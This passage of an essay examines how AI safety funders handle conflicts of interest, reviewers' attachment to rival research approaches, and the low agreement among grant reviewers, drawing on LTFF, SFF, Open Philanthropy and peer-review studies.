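Other commenters thought the draft allowed too many conflicted managers to vote. Habryka's defence had three premises:

1. The manager with a tie to the applicant often knows most about the project.
2. That manager can't pass the knowledge on in the time available.
3. Without it, colleagues reject good grants or approve them on trust.

He concluded that a fund that relied heavily on recusal would miss many of its best grants, or would appear to exclude the recused person while letting them decide in practice.

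Habryka said that usually only one or two managers had enough context to assess a given grant, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had worked closely on the projects it grew out of and were therefore the best informed about whether to fund it.

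In the comments on *Request for Feedback*, one reader doubted that people could be reasonably objective about a housemate, a close friend or a former partner, especially one who badly needed the money. If so, the person who knows an applicant best may be a poor judge of them. Another reader answered that successful chief executives regularly decide whether to promote or fire people they are close to. But a chief executive who keeps a bad employee will probably notice the damage, whereas a fund manager may never learn that a friend's project they funded was weak.

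Commenters objected most directly to the claim that knowledge can't be passed on. They said a recused manager could still supply facts and even a recommendation while the others voted. This would also make a second person look into the grant, which Habryka wanted anyway. One commenter compared it to hiring, where an employee can recommend a friend and leave the interview to someone else.

Habryka replied that recused people tend to stop arguing for a grant at all. The fund's part-time managers could together spend no more than about an hour on each grant they made. A recused manager could explain in a minute that the encoded-reasoning team's last detector had failed on a larger model, but would need much longer to explain why the team has good instincts about what to try next, and colleagues would have little way to check.

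If colleagues can't check what a recused manager tells them, their votes mostly reflect how far they trust that manager. Habryka thought this was less accountable than an open vote by someone with a known conflict. One critic agreed that relying on trust would defeat the purpose of recusal, but concluded that the other managers should research the application themselves. The critic thought this would also reduce an unfair advantage for people already in the community, since an outsider with an equally good project has no friend on the committee to explain it. Another commenter suggested hiding the final discussion and votes from the recused manager, so that colleagues would feel less pressure to agree.

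Habryka also worried that recusal creates a bad incentive by putting projects at a disadvantage for building relationships with grantmakers. But if fund managers can vote on their friends' proposals, people will have a reason to cultivate friendships with them, since a friend could be an informed supporter with a vote.

Conflicts of interest sometimes prevent good projects from being funded. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Scott Alexander's small grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications. It lists "complicated conflicts of interest" as one reason the programme couldn't fund some great ideas, along with lack of money and lack of time to evaluate proposals. It does not give the number of projects that went unfunded because of conflicts.

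Habryka's argument is strongest for a committee of part-time reviewers with one specialist in each subject, as the Long-Term Future Fund was, and weaker for a funder that can pay someone to spend a week on a proposal. His own practice was more moderate than the draft. If the only strong supporters of a grant had a mild conflict, the fund sought more outside references and still took those supporters' votes into account.

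### What the fund did next

Commenters also objected to making past relationships public. They worried that even a two-week romance might stay linked to someone's name online, and that this might deter people from applying. Habryka pointed out that recusals were generally private, so a manager could avoid publicity by recusing themselves, and that grantees would see any write-up before publication. Other commenters wanted more openness because the fund's donors had no other way to check on it. They contrasted these donors with the handful advised by Open Philanthropy, who could ask for private details.

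One proposed compromise was to report every possible conflict to a third party inside the organisation, who would choose a response and keep a confidential record. Australian government agencies do something similar. Habryka was wary because he had seen organisations keep adding boards until nobody felt responsible for anything.

EA Funds later adopted an internal policy, still labelled a beta version, that reversed both of the draft's main choices. Managers with a close friendship, a close working relationship or a shared home would normally withdraw from both the discussion and the vote. They had to tell the fund's chair that they had a conflict, but not what kind, and the fund did not have to tell the public anything. They also gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write frankly.

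The policy kept part of Habryka's argument as an exception. A recused manager could still give information, as an outside referee would. If nobody else could judge the proposal well, the fund would first try to send it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, the chair and the head of EA Funds would discuss the case, and the fund preferred a conflicted evaluation to none. This exception could come up often in a small field. One example in the policy was a technical AI safety proposal from a housemate of the only manager who knew the research area.

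The fund closed in August 2026, so neither version governs new grants by its managers under its name. *Closing the LTFF* does not set out a conflict rule for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, but it does describe one new conflict. The old fund's managers were to oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started. Lightcone agreed to waive its 3% platform fee and the 2% fee for evaluators on this money, which together would have come to $50,000 on every $1 million. Waiving a fee removes the financial stake and lets a funder keep the reviewer, but a conflict arising from friendship cannot be removed this way.

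### Recusal at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has shown that a group of part-time reviewers can work even when members regularly recuse themselves. In an earlier round, the reviewers, called Recommenders, looked through the applicants and declared their conflicts, and the group voted on each declaration at its first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the core process has since stayed the same, apart from a new preliminary round of evaluation.

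Recusal hurts an applicant less at the Survival and Flourishing Fund than at a funder whose committee needs a majority, because each Recommender directs money separately and one enthusiast can make up for a colleague who has to abstain. In 2025 MIRI applied while its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Recommenders. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which only $46,000 came from the Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares sat, and the rest from the Freedom Track. The fund did not publish individual recommendations, so the split may reflect what the Freedom Track's Recommenders preferred rather than the recusals. The result still shows that an organisation can receive a large recommendation without its own leaders' support.

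The rule doesn't cover looser connections. One Recommender from the earlier round thought applicants did better if they associated with insiders without creating a clear conflict, though he wasn't recommending this. Two Recommenders could also support each other's organisations without breaking the rule, although the same Recommender found his colleagues cooperative and saw no such strategic behaviour.

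In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which arranges the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, added a review step with more obvious institutional interests. The company can refuse to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good, and it asked nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants to help it decide. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company had previously recommended funding for these organisations or worked with them, and that it particularly values advice from groups active in the same area as a proposed grant.

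Such groups are well placed to notice risks, but they may compete with the applicant for staff, attention and money. Three of the four that agreed to be named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations for grants in the 2025 round. Participants can abstain, and their opinions are not binding. The company shares the number of positive and negative opinions with Recommenders but keeps each organisation's answers confidential, so an applicant cannot find out whether a competitor opposed its grant.

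### Open Philanthropy and the OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. In a short section at the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

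Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI, which was receiving the grant, while also advising Open Philanthropy. Both had helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's research the previous year. Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI were personal, and joining its board would add an institutional one. The Long-Term Future Fund's later draft policy called for public disclosure, but not recusal, when people shared a house.

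Readers could now discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but they could not tell how it had handled the conflicts. Open Philanthropy said it had proposed this grant after OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research. It relied heavily on its technical advisors' views in concluding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its plans. It did not say which advisors it had consulted or whether anyone had recused themselves. The grant investigator reviewed the announcement but was not named in it.

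Open Philanthropy also considered close ties an advantage. It expected most of the benefit to come from working with OpenAI, not from the money, and thought existing informal relationships between the two staffs would help. But the partnership would make the grant harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy planned to consider a renewal after three years, partly by asking whether its own involvement was doing any good. If Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board then, his organisation would be judging work he had helped to oversee.

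Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing relationships. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some disclosures had unnecessarily intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that the organization's views on what was worth sharing had changed. It removed most past disclosures from its website but kept a few, including some that other people had already discussed publicly. Grant investigators still had to report relevant relationships to whoever approved the grant. Open Philanthropy argued that ruling out every grant involving a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

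One commenter on Habryka's draft said this change made him trust Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, because he now had to assume that any decision might be biased. The privacy argument is reasonable for a former partner or a friend, but harder to apply to a board seat or a job. These are often public already, and a funder could publish them without revealing much about anyone's private life.

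The current rules are more formal. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grantmakers keep a list of possible conflicts and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, mentees and financial interests. The legal team reviews the lists and recommends a response, which can be telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or fully recusing the grantmaker.

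The legal team considers how serious the conflict is and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The same friendship could therefore lead to recusal in a large subfield but only disclosure in a small one. This is sensible if the alternative is an uninformed decision, but it gives the weakest protection where ties are most common. Disclosure to approvers also protects less than it used to, because a typical grant now needs only one approval besides the grantmaker's.

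Some of the rules are meant to prevent conflicts. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and must disclose any gift worth over $50 that they can't politely refuse. Coefficient Giving generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, because a board member owes loyalty to the organisation and may have to keep its secrets. It suggests attending as an observer or giving detailed feedback instead. The summary Open Philanthropy published in 2025 had no section on nonprofit boards. A partnership like the one with OpenAI would now go against the general advice, though the policy still allows board service under certain conditions.

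### Companies and advisers in the Alignment Project

UK AISI has published much less about conflicts of interest than about its other procedures. In its answers to applicants, it said it would consider conflicts from the first stage onwards to keep the assessment fair, but it did not define a conflict or say when a reviewer must withdraw. It gave applicants an email address for concerns about their Research Sponsor. An applicant could use it to report a personal conflict with the sponsor, but not with a panel member whose name AISI had not published.

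The companies that help pay for the programme could gain or lose from the research it funds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are members of the coalition, and OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. A company that builds AI may want the safety methods a project produces, but may be less keen on research that exposes faults in its products or strengthens the case for costly regulation. Whether such interests affected any grant depends on the companies' role in choosing projects.

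OpenAI's statement that its money did not influence selection is not independent evidence, and it does not cover Anthropic or Microsoft. AISI allowed coalition members to score applications by their own criteria, but that is not evidence that any company did so or that its scores changed a decision.

Companies may also benefit after a project ends. Grant recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI told applicants that limits on publishing would depend on the project and its funding source, and that projects backed by venture capital might face more limits. A team studying weaknesses in a co-funder's models would have good reason to settle the publishing terms before signing.

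The advisory board has ties to both funders and applicants. Tax filings compiled by the grants website Grantable list Zico Kolter as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. He also receives research funding from Schmidt Sciences, another member of the coalition. Schmidt Sciences disclosed this funding when the programme began, and said it had also supported Yoshua Bengio's safety research.

Bengio was already on the board when the UK government launched the programme. His nonprofit, LawZero, later won a grant for an AI system designed to explain and check hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. In its announcement, AISI named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he was an adviser to the programme.

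A founder has an institutional stake in whether their organisation gets a grant. But UK AISI gave the decision to a panel and a selection board, and there is no public evidence that Bengio or any other adviser saw or scored an application or influenced the result. UK AISI describes the advisers' role as giving general guidance on research priorities, which could still help an adviser's own organisation even if no one intervened in a particular case. UK AISI could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing whether advisers had access to applications and how it handled proposals from their organisations.

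## Reviewers who favour a rival research approach

A reviewer with no ties to a team may still be almost certain to mark down its proposal because they think the whole line of research is a mistake. Such a reviewer has an agenda commitment, which is a prior belief that one research approach is right, held without any personal stake in the grant. Recusal rules do not help because the reviewer has no relationship to declare.

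Some authorities treat a reviewer's preference for a rival approach as a conflict of interest. *Confirmation bias and quantitative approach in psychiatry* quotes the French health regulator, whose definition of an intellectual interest includes defending a school of thought. For *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* (2012), Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues interviewed 98 reviewers and applicants in a French programme for hospital research. Conflicts between disciplines or schools of thought had been experienced or suspected by 49 of them, and rivalry or cronyism by 28. Intellectual and personal interests overlap, because a researcher who has spent ten years on an approach gains standing when it attracts money. But a funder can usually replace a reviewer who is married to an applicant, whereas it would struggle to find one who understands alignment research and has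 no opinion about which approaches will work.

Imagining a different team or a different approach helps to distinguish personal rivalry from commitment to a research agenda. A reviewer who would score the same proposal higher if another team submitted it probably has something against the applicants. If the reviewer would instead give the same team a higher score for an equally good project that used another approach, the objection is probably to the approach.

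Ordinary expert judgement depends more on a proposal's details than an agenda commitment does. A reviewer who says that the encoded-reasoning detector needs ten times as much data would change their mind if the team had the data. An agenda commitment may have started as this kind of judgement, and it may be correct. But a reviewer with such a commitment gives nearly the same answer to every proposal of the same type, so a funder learns little from the review about the particular proposal.

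### Two honest reviewers

Suppose a group of mathematicians wants $400,000 to work out how an AI system could check that a modified version of itself would keep the same goals. A competing proposal would test current language models for deception. Two reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, have no ties to either team and agree that both are excellent and equally likely to finish their work.

Ruth and Daniel also agree on how useful each project would be in two possible futures. In the first, present-day machine learning leads to dangerous AI soon. The theory would then come too late and fit neural networks badly, so it is worth 1 point, while the tests are worth 6. In the second, this doesn't happen and there is time to build on the theory, so it is worth 10 points, while the tests would be out of date and worth only 2. Ruth thinks the first future has an 80% chance, and Daniel puts it at 20%.

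| Proposal | Value if machine learning leads to dangerous AI soon | Value if not | Ruth's score | Daniel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Tests of current models | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Ruth's score for the theory is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and the other scores are calculated the same way. She would fund the tests and he would fund the theory, though they agree about everything in both proposals. A reviewer's choice changes at a probability of about 62%, so two reviewers who put it at 55% and 70% would also choose differently.

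The numbers are invented, but Open Philanthropy's advisors reasoned similarly in 2016, when they thought MIRI's theoretical programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. If Ruth is right about the future, her low score is good advice. So a funder shouldn't try to remove all such beliefs from its reviews, but it needs to know when a score rests mainly on a forecast so it can decide whether to use the reviewer's forecast or its own.

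### What alignment researchers disagree about

Several disagreements could affect reviews in this way:

- Some researchers want a mathematical account of goals, agency and reasoning before anyone builds very powerful AI. Others expect to learn more from experiments on the models that already exist.
- Many hope to align moderately capable AI with current methods and then have it help align its successors. Critics expect those methods to fail on AI much smarter than people.
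- Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators, and look for safeguards that would hold anyway.
- Most technical work concerns a single model, but some researchers think that the main dangers will come from many AI systems interacting.
- Some people would spend more on political advocacy and less on research of any kind, and others care more about the harm AI does now than about future catastrophes.

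A funder can favour one research approach before it chooses any reviewers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited proposals in 2026 on the safety of AI systems that act for different people and interact with one another. The call excluded purely conceptual or philosophical work with no technical element or plausible route to technical use. Stating this in advance at least lets theorists whose work is excluded avoid writing proposals that reviewers could not fund.

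### Complaints about funders

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, draws the most complaints because it is so much larger than the other funders. One forum commenter argued that it was counting on AI-assisted alignment while underfunding the theory needed for that approach to work. In the commenter's view, people cannot safely ask an AI to solve alignment until they understand the problem well enough to pose the right question. Academics can make steady progress on experiments without that understanding, and grantmakers can assess the results fairly easily. The commenter said promising people were therefore doing work they did not believe in because those were the jobs available, and reported recently meeting two who had more or less burned out.

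In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas reflected what its staff knew, and it held entirely new approaches to a high bar. This does not show that staff were prejudiced against theory, since a funder may reasonably prefer work it can judge well. Some of its staff do come from experimental research. For example, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, program officer Jake Mendel was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Trainees who help draft future calls also gather opinions from many outsiders, which could correct for the staff's preferences if the outsiders don't all share them.

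The former head of the Center for AI Policy, who had his own grievance against the funders, made a similar complaint in 2025 about research and advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and said good policy ideas were going unused because nobody was drafting them as legislation or lobbying for them. He thought grantmakers with research backgrounds might be more comfortable funding research proposals, or might see their merits more easily. He sent a draft to the five largest funders a week before publication. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections affected his main point.

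Applicants in other parts of AI research have complained too. In *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, Krumsvik and Johansen (2026) describe Norway's competition for national AI centres, which funded six of 50 applications. The call was open to all disciplines, including their own field, education. They say that the Research Council of Norway's events for applicants mostly presented AI as a subject for science and engineering, and that the panel's feedback on their rejected proposal was too brief and inconsistent to learn from. They admit they had no access to the panel's discussions and cannot establish bias from one case.

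None of these complaints distinguishes bias from other reasons for rejection. A funder that rejects most theoretical proposals may be prejudiced against theory, but the proposals may also have been weak, or the funder may have had good reason to expect the work to fail. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how the funder treated theoretical and experimental proposals of similar quality. AI safety funders have published no such comparison, so the best evidence on whether reviewers favour their own approach comes from larger scientific fields.

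### Favouring one's own school

Travis and Collins (1991), two sociologists, observed grant committees at the Science and Engineering Research Council, then a major UK government funder. They thought reviewers' preference for people who shared their scientific outlook, which they called cognitive particularism, mattered more than "old boys" helping their friends. Critics of peer review had mostly worried about the latter, but Travis and Collins thought it would have little effect on the overall direction of science. Favours to friends may partly cancel out if the friends work on different things, whereas favours to a school of thought all push research the same way. Their observations show how this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

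*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers at *PLOS ONE*, which asked reviewers to judge only a paper's scientific validity, not its importance. Reviewers gave scores about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale for each step closer they were to a paper's authors in the co-authorship network.

Reviewers who had written with an author's co-author gave better scores than more distant reviewers, though neither group had much to gain, so favours to friends cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who are close in the network belong to the same school of thought. They also cite an analysis of millions of biomedical papers in which a shared preference for certain methods best predicted who worked together.

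When a funder's conflict-of-interest rules exclude an applicant's recent co-authors, they probably also exclude many of the people who believe in the applicant's approach. In a subfield with only a handful of reviewers, most of those who remain could be sceptics.

### Better informed and more biased

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes data on almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

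Good researchers get cited more, so simply comparing cited applicants with others would confuse bias with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members. Some had been cited by more permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, the published paper found that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of winning by 2.2%.

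Li then had to separate bias from better information. Related reviewers who were only better informed would help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while those who were only biased would help or hurt both alike. She measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the same subject soon after the review. She could do this even for failed applications because NIH applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished.

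Li found that related reviewers favoured work in their own area but were also better at telling which of it was good. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The net benefit of including them is fairly small, and Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

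### Harsher on work close to home

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) got what looks like the opposite result in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran an experiment inside a US medical school's competition for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and assigned each of them 15 of 150 short proposals at random, producing 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

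Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's expertise by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. Scores rose with distance, and the most distant reviewers scored proposals roughly one point higher on a ten-point scale than the closest ones did. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved the average proposal about 32 places.

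Reviewers also gave lower scores to novel proposals, meaning those that combined keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in earlier papers. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores. The researchers could not randomise novelty as they had randomised reviewers, or rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

They considered whether reviewers were protecting their own interests, for example by attacking competitors. They expected self-interested reviewers to react especially strongly to the proposals closest to their own work, or to proposals that were both close and novel, but found neither pattern. They concluded instead that experts notice more faults in work they know well.

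### Why the results differ

Both results could be right, because an expert may see more faults in a proposal close to their own work and still be more eager for someone to do that work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the setting. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names, discussed proposals as a committee, and were awarding grants averaging $1.7 million. In the medical school's experiment, reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals and the first-stage prizes were only $2,500, so they had less opportunity and less reason to promote their own area.

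Each team also measured closeness differently, by citations, keywords or co-authorship, and none asked whether the reviewer believed in the applicant's approach. A reviewer may cite a paper to attack it, and Ruth and Daniel could have almost identical keywords in their publications.

Grant review in alignment is usually more like the NIH's, because reviewers typically know who is applying and may argue for a grant in a discussion. I therefore expect reviewers to favour their own area somewhat, but also to judge work within it better. The penalty for novelty may also carry over, which would be bad for a young field that needs new ideas.

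The size of these effects is harder to generalise to alignment research. Li used citations as a rough measure of quality, but citations in alignment partly reflect how many people already work on an approach. Medical researchers in the same disease area also tend to agree on what counts as success. But some alignment researchers think a rival approach would fail even if everyone working on it did excellent work, so a reviewer's commitment to an agenda could change a score by much more than one point in ten.

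### Opposed reviewers on each proposal

Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from diverse professional networks. For an alignment proposal, that could mean choosing one reviewer who believes in the approach and one who doesn't. The sceptic might notice an assumption that its supporters take for granted.

Averaging their scores would be a poor way to use them, because the choice of reviewers would largely decide the winner. The average of Ruth's and Daniel's scores favours the theory by 5.5 to 4.0, but adding two more reviewers who share Ruth's beliefs makes it favour the tests by 4.6 to 4.2. *Research Funding*, an article arguing for lotteries in US medical research, points out that when few proposals succeed, one negative review is often enough to get a proposal rejected. A rule that gave every proposal a committed opponent could then favour projects that nobody strongly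 dislikes.

The funder would learn more by asking each reviewer what they expect to happen in AI and which of those expectations most affects their score. A panel can also restrain its own members. Abdoul and colleagues watched a French panel react strongly against reviewers who defended their disciplines too hard, and the panel's president reminded one reviewer that not all of their projects could be perfect.

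Sceptical reviewers are also hard to find, since people who study a narrow subject mostly chose it because they think it is promising. A sceptic will often come from outside the subject and may not know the method, in which case the funder gets a second opinion on the approach but not on the proposed plan.

### Separate tracks by outlook

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main, freedom and fairness tracks let groups with different outlooks recommend grants separately. In 2024 all three could consider any applicant who had received an initial speculation grant.

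The tracks made very different choices. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results, the Fairness Track recommended about $2.26 million, and 93% of it was for organisations that got nothing from the other two tracks, including university groups at Brown and Berkeley. The Freedom Track was the only one to recommend money for MIRI ($54,000), for the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research ($213,000), and for a project called Eisenstat Research Directions ($103,000). The fund also calculated the grants that would have resulted from an equal-weighted average of all twelve Recommenders, and these three would have received nothing.

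This is good evidence that separate tracks can support work that a single group would pass over, but it doesn't show that the work was better. The tracks represent values such as freedom and fairness, not theories of alignment, so MIRI's support may have depended on the views of one or two people who happened to be on the Freedom Track.

Someone still has to decide how much money each track gets. Before the 2024 round, the fund estimated $3 million to $10 million for the main track and $1 million to $3 million for each of the others. A funder that created a track for theory would face the same choice, and its own commitment to a research agenda could determine that track's budget. Each track also needs several reviewers, which is difficult when there are so few.

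### Several independent funders

Applicants who meet a hostile reviewer at one funder can try another, if another has enough money. In 2025 they had few alternatives. Manifund estimated that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety that year, Longview $60 million, Macroscopic $30 million and the OpenAI Foundation nothing. Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total was therefore about 82%. Based on Manifund's estimates for 2026, that share would fall to about 59% if Longview gives $350 million, or 65% if it gives $200 million.

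More funders help only if they hold different views. Two foundations that consult the same specialists tend to reach the same judgement, and funders in this field often hire from one another. A theorist may gain more from one funder with unusual tastes, such as ARIA with its interest in category theory, than from three that resemble Coefficient Giving. Unlike the other remedies, though, independent funding does not require anyone to persuade the largest funder to change its mind first.

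### Scoring execution apart from approach

A funder can also ask reviewers separately how well the team would carry out the plan and how much success would matter. Ruth and Daniel would agree on the first question and give opposite answers to the second. The funder would then know that the team is strong and that the reviewers disagree about the future. If Ruth had given only a single low score, the funder might have mistaken it for criticism of the mathematics.

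Reviewers in other fields seem willing to judge a proposal by the standards of its own discipline, even when they prefer other methods. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) drew on 81 interviews about fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences, and found that panelists thought this was fair. These are the panelists' own accounts of how they judged proposals, and Mallard and colleagues observed only three of the panels directly.

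The separation would not be complete. The *PLOS ONE* reviewers were judging only validity and still favoured authors close to them, so beliefs about the approach probably affect scores for execution too. Separate scores would still be easy to try, since they require a second box on the form but no extra reviewers.

The funder could set a rough budget for each approach, publish its reasons, and let people who know an approach rank the proposals within it. Specialists would then do what Li found them most useful for, telling good work from bad in their own area, without deciding how much money that area deserves. This would work badly for proposals that fit none of the existing approaches, so the funder would need to set aside some money for them.

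## How far reviewers agree about the same proposal

Two reviewers can give the same proposal very different scores even if neither has a stake in it or a favourite approach to defend. If this happens often, an applicant's chances depend heavily on which reviewers the funder asks. Researchers have studied disagreement among grant reviewers for more than forty years, mostly in medicine and the social sciences. The organisers of a large machine-learning conference have also had two committees judge the same papers on two occasions.

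### Measuring agreement

Suppose three reviewers score four AI safety proposals from 1 to 10.

| Proposal | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematical theory of goals | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tests for deception | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewer's average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) defines inter-rater reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The formula is ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance between proposals and σ² is the variance among the scores that different reviewers give the same proposal. Reliability is 1 when reviewers always agree, and 0 when two reviewers' scores for the same proposal are no more alike than their scores for two different proposals.

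In the table, the variance within a row averages 3. The four row averages have a variance of 2. Since each is an average of only three scores, luck alone would produce a variance of about 3/3 = 1, which leaves 1 for real differences between the proposals. The reliability is therefore 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

Some of the disagreement comes from harsh or lenient marking. Anna's scores are on average a point higher than the group's, and Ben's are a point lower. With this corrected, all three scores for the encoded-reasoning proposal are 7, but the scores for the other proposals remain scattered, and reliability rises only to about 0.29.

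Random error is another source of disagreement. Carla might have given the last proposal a 4 if she had read it on a better day. She and Ben may also really disagree about testing current models, and would still disagree however often they reread the proposal. The funder can't tell random error from a difference of opinion using the table alone. It would have to ask the reviewers for their reasons, or have them score the same proposals again after forgetting their first scores. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the three sources level noise, occasion noise and pattern noise, terms taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors.

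Averaging several independent reviews cancels out part of the disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For the three reviewers in the table, this is 3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5.

### Grant review in other fields

The best-known early experiment is by Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), who had a second group of experts review 150 real applications to the NSF. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) reports that about a quarter of the applications would have received a different decision from the second group, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that an application's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

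Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council, the UK's largest funder of social science. The correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal was about 0.2. Applicants could nominate some of their own reviewers, and 59% of reviews by these nominees gave the top grade, compared with 17% of reviews by independent reviewers. The correlation between the two groups' scores was only 0.07. A grantmaker who relies on references supplied by applicants may have the same problem.

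Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed about two thirds of them. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Completely removing differences in how harshly reviewers mark would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Training reviewers to use the scale in the same way is therefore unlikely to increase agreement much.

Specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although they had been predicted to agree more. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ, or the funders may have sent them the most complicated applications. Reviewers who had to examine a proposal in depth disagreed about 6% less than those who didn't. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so neither difference is clear evidence of cause and effect.

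The next table compares these results with others that Erosheva and colleagues collected or calculated. The Austrian figure is from Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. All the figures for three reviewers follow from the Spearman–Brown formula or agree with it.

| Funder | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of three |
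|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Australian Research Council, without the weakest 22% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Economic and Social Research Council | 4,144 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| US National Institutes of Health | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

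Whether these numbers count as good depends partly on the cutoff used. Erosheva and colleagues follow a rule of thumb and call values from 0.6 to 0.74 good, while Hesselberg and colleagues use the word only for 0.75 and above. By the stricter standard, three reviewers are too few to reach "good" at any of these funders.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reported much higher agreement. Experts judging applications for European Union research fellowships and training grants usually gave similar scores, which the researchers thought might be partly due to the high quality of the applications. But reviewers can give similar scores and still have low reliability if most proposals score about the same. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed by fewer points than those at the other three Norwegian funders, yet the foundation had the lowest reliability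 of the four. Its scores had the narrowest spread, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between proposals.

### Agreement about the best proposals

The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). The team recreated the National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement in either the scores or the written criticism. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the team as saying that each reviewer was consistent in how many points they took off for a weakness, but that reviewers differed from one another.

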